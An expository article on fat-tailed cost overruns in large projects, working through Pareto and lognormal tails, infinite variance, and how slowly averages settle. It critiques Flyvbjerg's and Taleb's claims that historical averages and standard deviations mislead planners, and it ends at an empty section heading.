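# Fat-tailed risk in large projects and the limits of historical averages and variance

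## How project risk is usually measured, and the objection to it

Railways, dams, power stations and government computer systems often cost more than their owners expected when they decided to build. Cost risk is the chance of such an overrun and its possible size. The usual way to measure it is to calculate the average and spread of overruns on past projects, then budget for the next project accordingly. This works well as long as no single project differs very much from the rest. Some researchers argue that the method fails for certain kinds of project because a few extreme overruns account for much of the total loss, which makes the average and spread a poor guide to the next project.

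### Estimates, decisions and contingency

A cost estimate starts from a base cost, which is the quantities of everything the project needs multiplied by their prices, with no allowance yet for things going wrong. Planners revise the estimate many times, and at some point the owner commits the money to build, which many industries call the final investment decision. The cost ratio is the project's actual cost divided by the cost estimated at that decision. A ratio of 1.0 means the project came in on budget, and 1.5 means a cost overrun of 50 percent.

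The size of a measured overrun depends a good deal on the date of the estimate. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024), a British guide to appraising transport schemes that the department has since replaced, recommends different additions to the base cost at different stages. For an IT project, the addition is 69 percent at the first outline, 50 percent at the middle stage and 42 percent at the full business case. For a road, the additions are 46, 23 and 20 percent. If one project's overrun is measured from its first outline and another's from its final budget, the two will therefore differ for reasons unrelated to how well either project went.

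Contingency is money in the budget above the base estimate to cover overruns. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives the example of an unusual civil engineering project with a base cost of £100 million. The planners add 66 percent, or £66 million, because estimates tend to be too low. They then find a specific risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million on a measure that prevents it entirely. This raises the base cost to £110 million and reduces the addition to £36 million, all of which is contingency because no other identified risk remains.

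### Ten invented bridges

Suppose an agency has built ten bridges, each estimated to cost £100 million when it decided to build. Their final costs, in millions of pounds, were 95, 95, 100, 100, 105, 105, 110, 120, 125 and 145. These ten costs form a small distribution, which describes which values occur and how often.

The mean, or average, is the total divided by ten, which gives £110 million and an average overrun of 10 percent. The median, or middle value, is £105 million. The mean is higher because the most expensive bridge raises it. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 225 here. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, £15 million, and indicates a typical distance from the mean. Planners also use percentiles. The P80 is the cost that 80 percent of comparable projects do not exceed. Eight of the ten bridges cost £120 million or less,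 so the P80 is £120 million. The P50 is the median.

Ten bridges are a small sample. If the agency kept building under the same conditions, the average cost of all its bridges would get closer and closer to a fixed value, the true mean. This is the law of large numbers, and it is why past averages are useful as forecasts. If the projects are independent and have a finite variance, the standard deviation of the average shrinks as more are built. It equals the standard deviation of a single project divided by the square root of the number of projects, which is about £4.7 million for ten bridges and about £0.5 million for a thousand.

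Analysts often also assume that outcomes follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, which the mean and standard deviation describe completely. About 16 percent of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above the mean and about 2 percent more than two. The probability falls rapidly beyond that. A bridge costing £200 million would be six standard deviations above the agency's mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion under a normal distribution.

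### Ordinary practice

The simplest tool is the uplift, a percentage that planners add to the base cost because similar projects have overrun by about that much. The Department for Transport's uplifts come from statistical work on completed projects and are meant to correct the estimate on average.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, reviewed earlier research on IT projects and found that most studies tended to report only means and standard deviations. One survey of 89 software projects gave a mean cost overrun of 10.2 percent and a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. A manager who drew a normal curve from those two numbers would expect an overrun of 200 percent or more about once in 50,000 projects.

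Larger organizations use Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst splits the project into components and gives each one a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost. A computer then draws a random cost for every component, adds them up, and repeats this thousands of times. The totals form a distribution from which the analyst can read any percentile. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives an example program of 32 unmanned aircraft, split into seven components that include the airframe, propulsion and software. The most likely costs add up to a point estimate of $2.47 billion, but in the simulation the program has only about a 15 percent chance of staying within that amount. The P50 is $2.61 billion and the P80 is $2.79 billion, so a manager who wants 80 percent confidence budgets about $320 million above the point estimate.

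The confidence level for a budget is a policy choice. In an example from the Department for Transport, a scheme has a base cost of £280,000, a P50 of £312,000, a mean of £320,000 and a P80 of £348,000. The department uses the mean for economic appraisal. For budgets, it suggests that the project could hold contingency up to the mean, while the organization holds the rest, up to the P80, at portfolio level.

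### The objection and its history

Gritsenko, Aaen and Flyvbjerg (2024) argue briefly against these methods in *Rethinking Digitalization and Climate*. The paper is mainly about the carbon footprint of digital technology, which they think nobody can predict, and they treat the costs of digital projects as one source of that uncertainty. Drawing on the 5,392 IT projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues had analyzed two years earlier, they write that project performance has infinite variance and an extremely fat tail, the tail being the part of a distribution that holds the extreme values. They report that almost one project in five runs over budget by 50 percent or more, and that the average overrun in that group is 447 percent. They add that fat tails "make historical data a poor predictor of the future", and conclude that variance and standard deviation cannot be the basis of risk management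 for digital projects.

The idea is much older than its use on projects. In 1900 the French mathematician Louis Bachelier modeled price changes on speculative markets as independent draws from a normal distribution. Mandelbrot (1963), in *The variation of certain speculative prices*, tested this model on cotton prices. He computed the average squared daily price change over longer and longer stretches of data and found that it kept changing erratically and showed no sign of approaching a limit, although the sample was enormous by the standards of economics. He proposed that there was no limit because the underlying variance was infinite. A curve with a tail exponent of 1.7 (a smaller exponent means a fatter tail) fitted both daily and monthly changes well. Mandelbrot also objected to setting large price moves aside because each had a known cause. He typically saw no gap between the supposed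 outliers and the rest, so any cutoff was arbitrary. It is tempting to set failed projects aside for the same reason, since each nearly always has its own explanation.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, popularized this way of thinking with his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, whose title became a name for rare, high-impact events that look explicable only afterwards. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) applied the term to projects. In its sample of 1,471 IT projects, the average cost overrun was an unremarkable 27 percent, but one project in six was a "Black Swan" with an average overrun of 200 percent. Those figures imply that the other five-sixths finished slightly below budget on average, so the 27 percent average describes few of the projects well. In the paper's best-known case, Levi Strauss planned a computer system for under $5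 million and later took a charge of $192.5 million. This case is weaker evidence because the charge was a company loss rather than a measure of the project's cost overrun, and the botched switchover had also shut the company's US distribution centers for a week.

*Overspend?* (2013), a follow-up on the public sector, put the chance of such a project at 18 percent and concluded that simple averages matter little. The research at this stage claimed only that the tail was fat. The 2022 study added the claim that the tail follows a power law, a specific mathematical form. The 2024 paper analyzes no new data and shares an author, Flyvbjerg, with the 2022 study, so the two count as one body of evidence.

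### Three claims in one

The objection joins three claims that can be true or false separately.

Whether the tails are fat has to be measured, and the answer may differ between software and bridges. Gritsenko and colleagues call a tail fat when extreme events are more probable than under a normal distribution. This broad definition includes distributions with finite variance, so showing that a tail is fat does not show that the variance is infinite, meaning that the sum defining it never converges.

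Gritsenko and colleagues argue that past data mislead, relying on a 2020 paper about pandemics, *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. In it, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argue that under fat tails the law of large numbers can work too slowly to be useful. For one distribution with a tail exponent of about 1.13, the average of 10<sup>14</sup> observations is only about as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. As a cautious rule of thumb, Taleb and his coauthors treat anything with a tail exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice. Cirillo gives the same rule in his section of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, and credits it to Taleb.

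All of this concerns averages. Taleb and colleagues also insist that a variable with unstable averages may have "extremely stable and informative tail properties", which past data can reveal. Their paper therefore supports a narrower claim than Gritsenko and colleagues make, that a past average may be a bad forecast while the same records remain useful for other purposes. Past data can also mislead because technology, contracts or regulation have since changed, but that problem is unrelated to tails and needs its own evidence.

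Whether a tool that uses the variance fails depends on the tool. Suppose the most expensive of the ten bridges discussed earlier had cost £645 million instead of £145 million.

| | Dearest bridge £145m | Dearest bridge £645m |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | £110m | £160m |
| Standard deviation | £15m | £162m |
| P80 from a normal curve | £123m | £296m |
| Median | £105m | £105m |
| P80 by counting bridges | £120m | £120m |

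One project out of ten has multiplied the standard deviation by almost eleven and raised the P80 that a planner would calculate from it. The mean, which does not depend on the variance, is now higher than the cost of nine of the ten bridges. The median and the P80 found by counting projects have not changed, so they are steadier measures. They are still not sufficient, since an agency that budgeted £120 million for the last bridge would be £525 million short.

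Gritsenko and colleagues also fault traditional risk management for assuming a normal distribution. This criticism is fair of managers who work from a mean and a standard deviation, but much less so of official guidance on simulation. In *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, GAO expects total costs to skew toward large overruns and resemble a lognormal distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal distribution.

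The weak point of the simulations is more likely to be their input ranges. Analysts typically give each component a triangular distribution, in which the probability falls to zero at the stated maximum. In the aircraft example, the seven maximum costs add up to about $100 million per aircraft, compared with $77 million for the most likely costs, so no run of the simulation can produce a cost more than 30 percent above the point estimate. GAO notes that expert opinion has covered only 60 to 85 percent of possible outcomes, and that estimators sometimes widen the ranges to compensate.

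## What a fat tail is and when variance is infinite

The triangular distributions used in cost simulations have a maximum, and the normal distribution falls so fast that in practice it almost has one too. Other distributions fall much more slowly. The simplest is the Pareto distribution, named after Vilfredo Pareto, an economist who studied the distribution of wealth at the end of the nineteenth century.

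### The Pareto tail

A Pareto distribution has a minimum value, m. The probability that an outcome X exceeds any larger value x is

P(X > x) = (m/x)<sup>α</sup>

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 1.5, doubling x divides the probability by about 2.8, and multiplying x by ten divides it by about 32. A smaller α makes the probability fall more slowly, so the tail is fatter.

Few quantities follow this rule over their whole range. More often it holds only above some minimum, and statisticians then say that the tail follows a power law (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007, *Power-law distributions in empirical data*). For project costs, m would be the cost ratio at which the rule begins to hold, and projects below it could have any distribution. Those projects don't affect whether the mean or variance is infinite, because outcomes below a fixed value can add only a finite amount to either.

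Cirillo's section of *Forecasting* has a more general definition, in which a slowly varying function L(x) replaces the constant m<sup>α</sup>. L is slowly varying if L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for any positive t. The rule then has to hold only approximately, but more closely as x grows.

### When the mean and the variance are infinite

We can divide the outcomes into bands, from m to 2m, from 2m to 4m, from 4m to 8m and so on. When α is 1.5, each band has about 35.4 percent of the probability of the band below it, but its values are twice as large, so it adds about 0.354 × 2 = 0.71 times as much to the mean. Contributions that shrink at this rate have a finite sum, so the mean is finite.

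The variance depends on squared values, which are four times as large in each band as in the band below. Each band therefore adds about 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 times as much as the one before it, and the total grows without limit. For any α, this multiplier is 2<sup>1−α</sup> for the mean and 2<sup>2−α</sup> for the average square. The total is finite only if the multiplier is below one, so the mean is finite only if α is greater than 1, and the variance only if α is greater than 2.

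The exact values take a little calculus. The probability density, which is the rate at which P(X > x) falls as x rises, is αm<sup>α</sup>/x<sup>α+1</sup>. To find the mean, multiply the density by x and add up over all values, which means integrating. Stopping at some large value T gives

αm/(α − 1) × [1 − (m/T)<sup>α−1</sup>]

If α is above 1, the term with T shrinks to zero as T grows, and the mean is αm/(α − 1). If α is below 1, the expression grows without limit. If α is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero, but the integral is m times the natural logarithm of T/m, which also grows without limit.

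The same steps with x<sup>2</sup> in place of x give the average square:

αm<sup>2</sup>/(α − 2) × [1 − (m/T)<sup>α−2</sup>]

This approaches αm<sup>2</sup>/(α − 2) if α is above 2 and otherwise has no limit. The variance is the average square minus the square of the mean, which simplifies to

αm<sup>2</sup> / [(α − 1)<sup>2</sup>(α − 2)]

Cirillo states the general rule: the average of X<sup>p</sup> is finite only if α is greater than p.

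The table below shows three Pareto distributions with m = 1 and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the Pareto distribution with α = 3.

| | Pareto, α = 3 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | Pareto, α = 0.9 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.26 | 1.59 | 2.16 | 1.5 |
| Chance of exceeding 2 | 12.5% | 35.4% | 53.6% | 28.2% |
| Chance of exceeding 10 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 12.6% | 5 in 10<sup>23</sup> |
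| Chance of exceeding 100 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1.6% | effectively zero |
| Mean | 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 1.5 |
| Variance | 0.75 | infinite | infinite | 0.75 |

The α = 3 and normal columns have the same mean and standard deviation, so a manager who knew only those two figures could not tell them apart. Yet one outcome in a thousand exceeds 10 in the Pareto case, while under the normal distribution this would practically never happen. A finite variance therefore does not guarantee that the normal distribution is a safe approximation.

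Compared with a normal distribution, a fat-tailed one has more outcomes near the mean, fewer moderate deviations and more extreme ones. For example, the normal distribution exceeds 2 more than twice as often as the Pareto distribution with α = 3. In a normal distribution, 68 percent of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the mean. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the share at 75 to 95 percent for tails as fat as those in financial markets.

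The few largest outcomes can make up much of the total. Newman shows in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that, for a tail exponent α, the top fraction F of outcomes accounts for F<sup>(α−1)/α</sup> of the total. The top 1 percent then accounts for about 5 percent of the total at α = 3 and about 22 percent at α = 1.5. As α falls toward 1, the share of even a tiny top fraction approaches 100 percent. Newman estimates a tail exponent of about 1.1 for the wealth of the richest Americans. If the whole population followed the same distribution, the richest fifth would hold 86 percent of all wealth.

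### What "infinite" means for real data

Infinite variance is a property of the distribution an analyst fits to the data. The sample is a finite list of finite numbers, so its variance is always finite, and a spreadsheet can calculate it even when the fitted distribution's variance is infinite.

In practice, infinite variance means that the variance calculated from a sample is unstable. Newman explains this instability for the mean, and the same reasoning applies to the variance. Suppose a researcher draws many samples from a distribution with infinite variance and calculates the variance of each. Most of the results may be modest, but occasionally one must be enormous, because otherwise the average over all the samples would be finite. The variance of one sample is therefore a poor guide to the variance of the next, and the sample variance does not settle on a value as the sample grows.

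In the 2022 study of IT projects by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the sample of 4,677 cost ratios had a standard deviation of 8.5. The largest ratio, about 280, came from a small workflow customization budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. Another project had a ratio of about 240. These two projects account for roughly 40 percent of the sample variance, and without them the standard deviation would be about 6.6. We would expect such dependence on two projects if the variance were infinite, but a distribution with a large finite variance could also produce it.

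No project can cost an infinite amount, because owners run out of money or cancel. Some upper limit must therefore exist, and with a limit the variance is finite. But the variance then depends almost entirely on where the limit lies, which is rarely clear from past projects. In the Pareto distribution with m = 1 and α = 1.5, for example, outcomes up to 100 contribute 27 to the average square, outcomes up to 10,000 contribute 297, and outcomes up to a million contribute 2,997. The mean is much less sensitive to the limit, since the corresponding contributions to it are 2.7, 2.97 and 2.997.

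When α is between 1 and 2, the mean exists but the variance does not, and the average of a growing sample eventually approaches the mean, though often very slowly. When α is 1 or below, there is, as Taleb and colleagues put it, nothing for the sample average to converge to. The median exists for every α and equals 2<sup>1/α</sup> times m.

### Scale invariance and the straight line

Taleb illustrates power laws with an imaginary population in which one person in 62.5 has more than $1 million, one in 250 more than $2 million, one in 1,000 more than $4 million and one in 4,000 more than $8 million. Each doubling of the threshold divides the number of people above it by four, which means the tail exponent is 2, at the border of infinite variance. The ratio is the same among millionaires as among people ten times richer, so the distribution has no typical scale, a property statisticians call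 scale invariance.

In a normal distribution, by contrast, the chance of exceeding a value falls by a larger factor each time the value's distance above the mean doubles. Going from one standard deviation above the mean to two divides the chance by about 7, going from two to four divides it by about 700, and going from four to eight divides it by about 50 billion.

Newman proves that only a power law is scale invariant. He supposes that multiplying x by any factor b multiplies the density p(x) by a factor g(b) that does not depend on x. Setting x to 1 shows that g(b) = p(b)/p(1). Differentiating with respect to b and then setting b to 1 gives x·p′(x) = c·p(x) for a constant c, and the only solutions of this equation are power laws.

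Scale invariance also explains the usual picture of a power law. Taking logarithms of the Pareto formula gives

log P(X > x) = α log m − α log x

On a graph with both axes logarithmic, this is a straight line with a slope of −α, while a normal distribution bends downward ever more steeply.

A line that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law, however, and its slope can be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 random numbers from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to a histogram of the numbers on logarithmic axes, which was long the standard method, and got a tail exponent of only 0.39. An exponent that low implies an infinite mean, but the true mean was 3. Fitting a line to the cumulative plot, which graphs the share of outcomes above each value, gave a much closer estimate of 1.48. But even an accurate slope does not show that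 the data follow a power law.

### The lognormal and other distributions that look similar

The lognormal distribution is the hardest to tell from a power law. The logarithm of a lognormal variable X is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The distribution can arise from multiplying many independent factors. All its moments (the averages of X, X<sup>2</sup> and every higher power) are finite, and its mean is e<sup>μ+σ²/2</sup>.

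On logarithmic axes, the slope of the lognormal density steepens by 2.3/σ<sup>2</sup> each time x grows tenfold. When σ is 0.5, it steepens by about 9, and the curvature is easy to see. When σ is 2, it steepens by less than 0.6, and the curve can look like a straight line over the range that most data cover.

Lognormal and Pareto distributions can give similar probabilities for large outcomes. A lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and σ = 2 has a 12.5 percent chance of exceeding 10, against 12.6 percent for the Pareto distribution with α = 0.9. The chance of exceeding 100 is 1.1 percent for the lognormal and 1.6 percent for the Pareto. They separate clearly only further out, where the chance of exceeding 1,000 is 0.03 percent for the lognormal and 0.2 percent for the Pareto. But the lognormal has a mean of 7.4, while the Pareto has no finite mean. An analyst would need many outcomes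 above 100 to choose between them, and project records may not contain enough.

*Regression to the Tail* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn, 2020), a study of what the Olympic Games cost, cites Taleb for the claim that a lognormal distribution behaves like a power law once σ exceeds 0.4. That threshold looks too low if it refers to the shape of the tail. On a log-log plot, a power law is a straight line, but the slope of a lognormal with σ = 0.4 steepens by about 14 for every tenfold increase in x. The threshold may be more defensible as a statement about how slowly averages settle, but the lognormal's variance is finite for any σ.

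A distribution can be skewed without having a fat tail. It is skewed to the right if its upper side stretches further than its lower side, as in the invented sample of ten bridges. The triangular distributions in cost simulations are often skewed too, but they have a fixed maximum and so cannot have a fat upper tail. A very wide range of values does not imply a power law either. Newman lists the abundance of North American bird species, which spans five orders of magnitude and is probably lognormal. The sizes of forest fires span six orders of magnitude, but they may follow a power law only up to a point, beyond which the probability falls exponentially.

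High kurtosis is also not enough to show that a tail is fat. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. Suppose nine projects in ten come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the tenth comes from one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3. The mixture has a kurtosis of about 8.3, but its tail still falls as fast as that of a normal distribution. A power law with a tail exponent of 4 or less has infinite kurtosis, so the kurtosis calculated from a sample means little. Taleb calculated how much of the sample kurtosis came from the single largest observation for various financial prices. It was 94 percent for silver over 46 years and 79 percent for the S&P 500 share index over 56 years. Under a normal distribution, it would have been about 0.8 percent.

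Some of the confusion arises because writers define their terms differently. Taleb uses "thick tails" for any distribution with higher kurtosis than the normal and reserves "fat tails" for power laws and other extreme cases. Cirillo limits fat tails to power laws, while Gritsenko and colleagues use a broader definition that also includes the lognormal.

Unlike a fat tail, a "black swan" in Taleb's sense depends on what an observer knows. It is an event with large consequences that falls outside what that observer could expect and model. The attacks of September 11 were a black swan for the victims but not for the terrorists. A very large, rare event that fits a person's statistical model is only a "grey swan" to that person. Fat tails make black swans more damaging but don't define them. By this standard, Flyvbjerg and Budzier used the term loosely in 2011 when they applied it to overruns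 that occur in one IT project in six, since these should not surprise a planner who knows that rate.

### Mild and wild randomness

Mandelbrot called randomness "mild" if it averages out and "wild" if it does not. Scientific American's *Benoit Mandelbrot and the wildness of financial markets* gives his example of mild randomness, a roulette wheel. Each spin is random, but the results average out over many spins and the casino makes its money. In wild randomness, a single freak event can matter.

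Taleb illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. If two people chosen at random have a combined height of 4.1 meters, most likely both are about 2.05 meters tall. If two others have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is roughly $35,999,000 and $1,000.

Under a normal distribution, the chance that two independent outcomes both lie more than three standard deviations above the mean is about 1.8 in a million, while the chance that a single outcome lies more than six above it is about one in a billion. A large total therefore almost always comes from two moderately large outcomes. For the Pareto distribution with m = 1 and α = 1.5, the chance that two independent outcomes both exceed 10 is 0.1 percent, while the chance that a single outcome exceeds 20 is 1.1 percent. If two projects whose costs follow this distribution together cost far more than expected, probably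 only one of them went badly wrong.

This pattern does not by itself imply infinite variance. The lognormal distribution, which has finite variance, also shows it far enough into its tail. Mandelbrot placed the lognormal in an intermediate category, "slow" randomness, in which outcomes average out but may take a very long time to do so. He reserved "wild" for distributions with infinite variance, which for a power law means a tail exponent of 2 or less.

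### Two conventions for α

The density of a Pareto distribution is proportional to 1/x<sup>α+1</sup>, so the density exponent is one more than the tail exponent, α. Both exponents describe the same distribution, but some authors use the letter α for the density exponent instead. Taleb and Cirillo report the tail exponent. Newman, Clauset and colleagues, and researchers who follow their methods report the density exponent.

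| | Tail exponent | Density exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean is infinite at or below | 1 | 2 |
| Variance is infinite at or below | 2 | 3 |
| IT projects (2022 study) | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Olympic Games (2020 study) | 1.2 to 1.7 | 2.2 to 2.7 |

Flyvbjerg is the lead author of both project studies, but they use different conventions. The Olympic paper reports 1.2 to 1.7 and the IT paper reports 2.3, which makes the tail for IT costs look much thinner than the tail for Olympic costs. On a common scale, the IT figure falls within the Olympic range.

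The formula in the IT paper shows which convention it uses. For cost ratios above 2.0, Flyvbjerg and colleagues give the density as 0.65 × (x/2.0)<sup>−2.3</sup>. The coefficient of a Pareto density written this way is the tail exponent divided by the minimum, so the tail exponent is 0.65 × 2.0 = 1.3. If a paper prints no formula, the reader can identify the convention from the threshold it gives for infinite variance, which is 2 for the tail exponent and 3 for the density exponent.

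A reader who mistakes 2.3 for a tail exponent would conclude that the variance is finite, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 among projects whose cost ratio is above 2.0. The reader would also calculate an average cost ratio of 3.5 for those projects and a 2.5 percent chance that any given one exceeds a ratio of 10. The fitted curve implies an average of 8.7 and a chance of 12.3 percent.

The opposite mistake is to take the Olympic figures for density exponents. Because they are all below 2, a reader who did this would wrongly conclude that the average overrun is infinite. Flyvbjerg and colleagues state in the Olympic paper that the fitted curves have finite means.

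Confusing the density exponent with the tail exponent matters most for the largest IT overruns. When the IT researchers raised the minimum cost ratio for their fit to anywhere from 7.1 to 18.8, the density exponent fell below 2. The tail exponent is therefore below 1, so both the mean and the variance are infinite in those fits. A reader who mistook the density exponent for the tail exponent would conclude that the variance is infinite but the mean is finite.

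## What happens to averages and standard deviations

Planners who average past cost ratios to forecast the next project expect the average to become more accurate as they add more projects. If the tail follows a power law, how quickly this happens depends on the tail exponent, α.

### How slowly the average settles

If the variance is finite, the typical error of an average of n independent outcomes shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−1/2</sup>, so halving the error takes four times as many projects. If α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks in proportion to n<sup>1/α−1</sup>, and halving it takes 2<sup>α/(α−1)</sup> times as many.

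| α | Projects needed to halve the error | Error after collecting 100 times as many projects |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times as many | 10% of what it was |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 22% |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 35% |
| 1.2 | 64 times | 46% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 66% |

The 2022 study of IT projects found a tail exponent of 1.3. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues refitted the curve to random resamples of their data, the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.20. That uncertainty matters a lot because the factor in the middle column is 8 at an exponent of 1.5 and 2,048 at 1.1.

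The ordinary rate comes from the central limit theorem. If we add up n independent outcomes with a finite variance, subtract the expected total and divide by √n, the result approaches a normal distribution as n grows. When the variance is infinite, the deviations of the total grow faster than √n, and this no longer works. Paul Lévy, a French mathematician, formulated a generalised central limit theorem that uses a larger divisor. For α between 1 and 2 it can be written as

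(S<sub>n</sub> − nμ) / (c n<sup>1/α</sup>) → Z

Here S<sub>n</sub> is the total of n outcomes, μ is the true mean, c is a constant that depends on the tail, and Z is a random variable with a stable distribution. Dividing the total by n gives the average and turns n<sup>1/α</sup> into n<sup>1/α−1</sup>, the rate in the table. The power 1/α appears because the largest of n outcomes grows roughly as n<sup>1/α</sup>, and when the variance is infinite, that outcome accounts for much of the total's deviation.

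The sum of several independent draws from a stable distribution has the same distribution as one draw, apart from a shift and a change of width. The normal distribution is the stable distribution with α = 2. Those with a smaller α have power-law tails with exponent α, so an average over many projects still has a fat tail. This fits Mandelbrot's finding that one exponent, 1.7, described both daily and monthly changes in cotton prices, since a monthly change is roughly a sum of daily ones.

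When α is exactly 2, the variance is infinite but the limit is still normal, with a divisor proportional to √(n log n). Convergence is very slow. In Taleb's simulations, totals of 1,000 Pareto outcomes with α = 2 were still far from normal.

### Why the average is usually too low

A Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1 and α = 1.2 has a mean of 6, but 88 percent of outcomes lie below 6. Rare, very large outcomes pull the mean up, and a small sample probably contains none of them. For example, only one outcome in 250 exceeds 100, so a sample of 50 has an 82 percent chance of containing none. A sample without one has an expected average of only 3.6.

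A larger sample brings the average closer to the true mean, but the average is still more likely to fall below it than above it. For a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the chance that the sample average is too low approaches 1/α as the sample grows. About five in six large samples therefore fall short at α = 1.2, and two in three at α = 1.5. The sample average is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible samples equals the true mean, because a few samples overshoot by enough to offset the many that fall short. An agency with only one sample cannot count on these errors to cancel out.

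Taleb recommends estimating α first and calculating the mean from it, because the exponent gives information about outcomes larger than any in the data. He reports that in his work with Cirillo on deaths in armed conflicts, the means calculated from fitted curves were 3.3 to 3.8 times the sample averages, depending on the smallest conflict they counted. The method relies on the fitted curve holding far beyond the data, and the calculated mean is very sensitive to α when α is close to 1. With a minimum outcome of 1, the mean is 4.3 at α = 1.3 and 11 at α = 1.1.

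The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the IT sample's average may understate the true mean. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023) specify in *Author's clarification* that 495 of the 4,677 projects had a cost ratio above 2.0, the point where their fitted curve begins. If the curve also holds beyond the largest ratio in the sample, about 280, then ratios larger than that contribute about 0.2 to the true mean. That is noticeable but not overwhelming compared with the sample average of 1.8.

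### A standard deviation that grows with the sample

If an outcome has a tail exponent of α, its square has an exponent of α/2, because X<sup>2</sup> exceeds x<sup>2</sup> exactly when X exceeds x. When α is below 2, the squares have an exponent below 1, so they have no finite mean. The sum of n squares grows as n<sup>2/α</sup>. Dividing by n and taking the square root shows that the sample standard deviation grows as n<sup>1/α−1/2</sup>.

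At α = 1.3, multiplying the sample size by 10 typically multiplies the standard deviation by 1.9, and multiplying it by 100 typically multiplies the standard deviation by 3.5. Two analysts studying the same kind of project could therefore report very different risks only because one had more data.

This complicates comparisons between studies. The standard deviation was 46 percentage points in the survey of 89 software projects and 850 in the sample of 4,677 IT projects, about 18 times as large. At α = 1.3, the difference in sample size would explain a factor of only about 3. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as chance or differences in the projects and in how the researchers collected the data.

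### Two normal curves for IT projects

A normal curve with the 2022 study's mean of 1.8 and standard deviation of 8.5 fits project costs very poorly. It gives a 42 percent chance that a project's cost will be negative. The table compares this curve with the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted.

| Cost ratio above | Normal curve | Fitted power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 0.5% |
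| 50 | 1 in 140 million | 1 in 620 |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn that managers who assume a normal distribution severely underestimate the chance of large overruns. This curve underestimates the risk only for ratios above about 24. Below that, it overestimates the risk, because a few extreme projects have inflated the standard deviation.

A normal curve based on ordinary projects understates the risk of large overruns. In *Overspend?*, Budzier and Flyvbjerg examined 1,355 public-sector IT projects, which cost about $130 million and lasted 35 months on average. Under the thin-tailed norm they used, about 99 projects in 100 should finish between 30 percent under budget and 25 percent over. But 18 percent overran by more than 25 percent, about 50 times as many as the norm implies. The median overrun was 130 percent in that group but zero across the whole sample.

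Budzier and Flyvbjerg do not explain how they set the range. They put its exact coverage at 99.3 percent, the share of a normal distribution that falls within the whiskers of a standard boxplot. Analysts calculate those whiskers from the middle half of the data, so the range probably describes only ordinary projects. If so, the comparison shows that the typical spread of projects is a bad guide to the number of large overruns. It does not show that the variance is infinite, since many skewed distributions with finite variance could also have 18 percent of projects above a limit as low as 25 percent. A note under one table goes further than the main text and states that the expected overrun of the outliers is infinite, but the paper presents no fitted curve to support this.

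### The claim about 10<sup>14</sup> observations

Taleb and colleagues estimate that, with a tail exponent of about 1.13, an average needs 10<sup>14</sup> observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 normal ones. The estimate comes from a table in Taleb's book that compares stable distributions with the normal. Taleb measures reliability by the average's mean absolute deviation, which is its expected distance from the true mean, because its standard deviation is infinite here.

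The scaling rule alone gives a much smaller number of observations. At α = 1.125, the value in Taleb's table, the error shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−1/9</sup>. To match the reduction from averaging 30 normal observations, n<sup>−1/9</sup> must equal 30<sup>−1/2</sup>, which gives n = 30<sup>4.5</sup>, or about 4.4 million observations.

The rest of the difference comes from the width of the distributions before any averaging. Taleb gives them all the same scale parameter, which sets the width of a stable distribution for a given α, but a single outcome at α = 1.125 still has about seven times the mean absolute deviation of a single normal outcome. Averaging away this factor of seven multiplies the number of observations needed by about 7<sup>9</sup>, or 40 million.

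| α | Same mean absolute deviation for a single outcome | Same scale parameter (Taleb) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 30 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 53 | 79 |
| 1.5 | 164 | 737 |
| 1.25 | 4,930 | 1.88 million |
| 1.125 | 4.4 million | 1.86 × 10<sup>14</sup> |

The middle column is more useful to a planner who wants to know how much averaging helps, because it compares variables that are equally spread out to begin with. Both columns are extremely sensitive to α. Taleb's *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018) puts the requirement at more than 10<sup>9</sup> for an exponent of about 1.14, so even his own figures differ by several orders of magnitude.

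At the IT projects' exponent of 1.3, the scaling rule gives about 1,600. By the same rule, the average of all 4,677 projects is about as reliable as an average of 50 normally distributed observations with the same mean absolute deviation. The average still carries some information, but far less than the number of projects suggests.

### Confidence intervals, group comparisons and correlations

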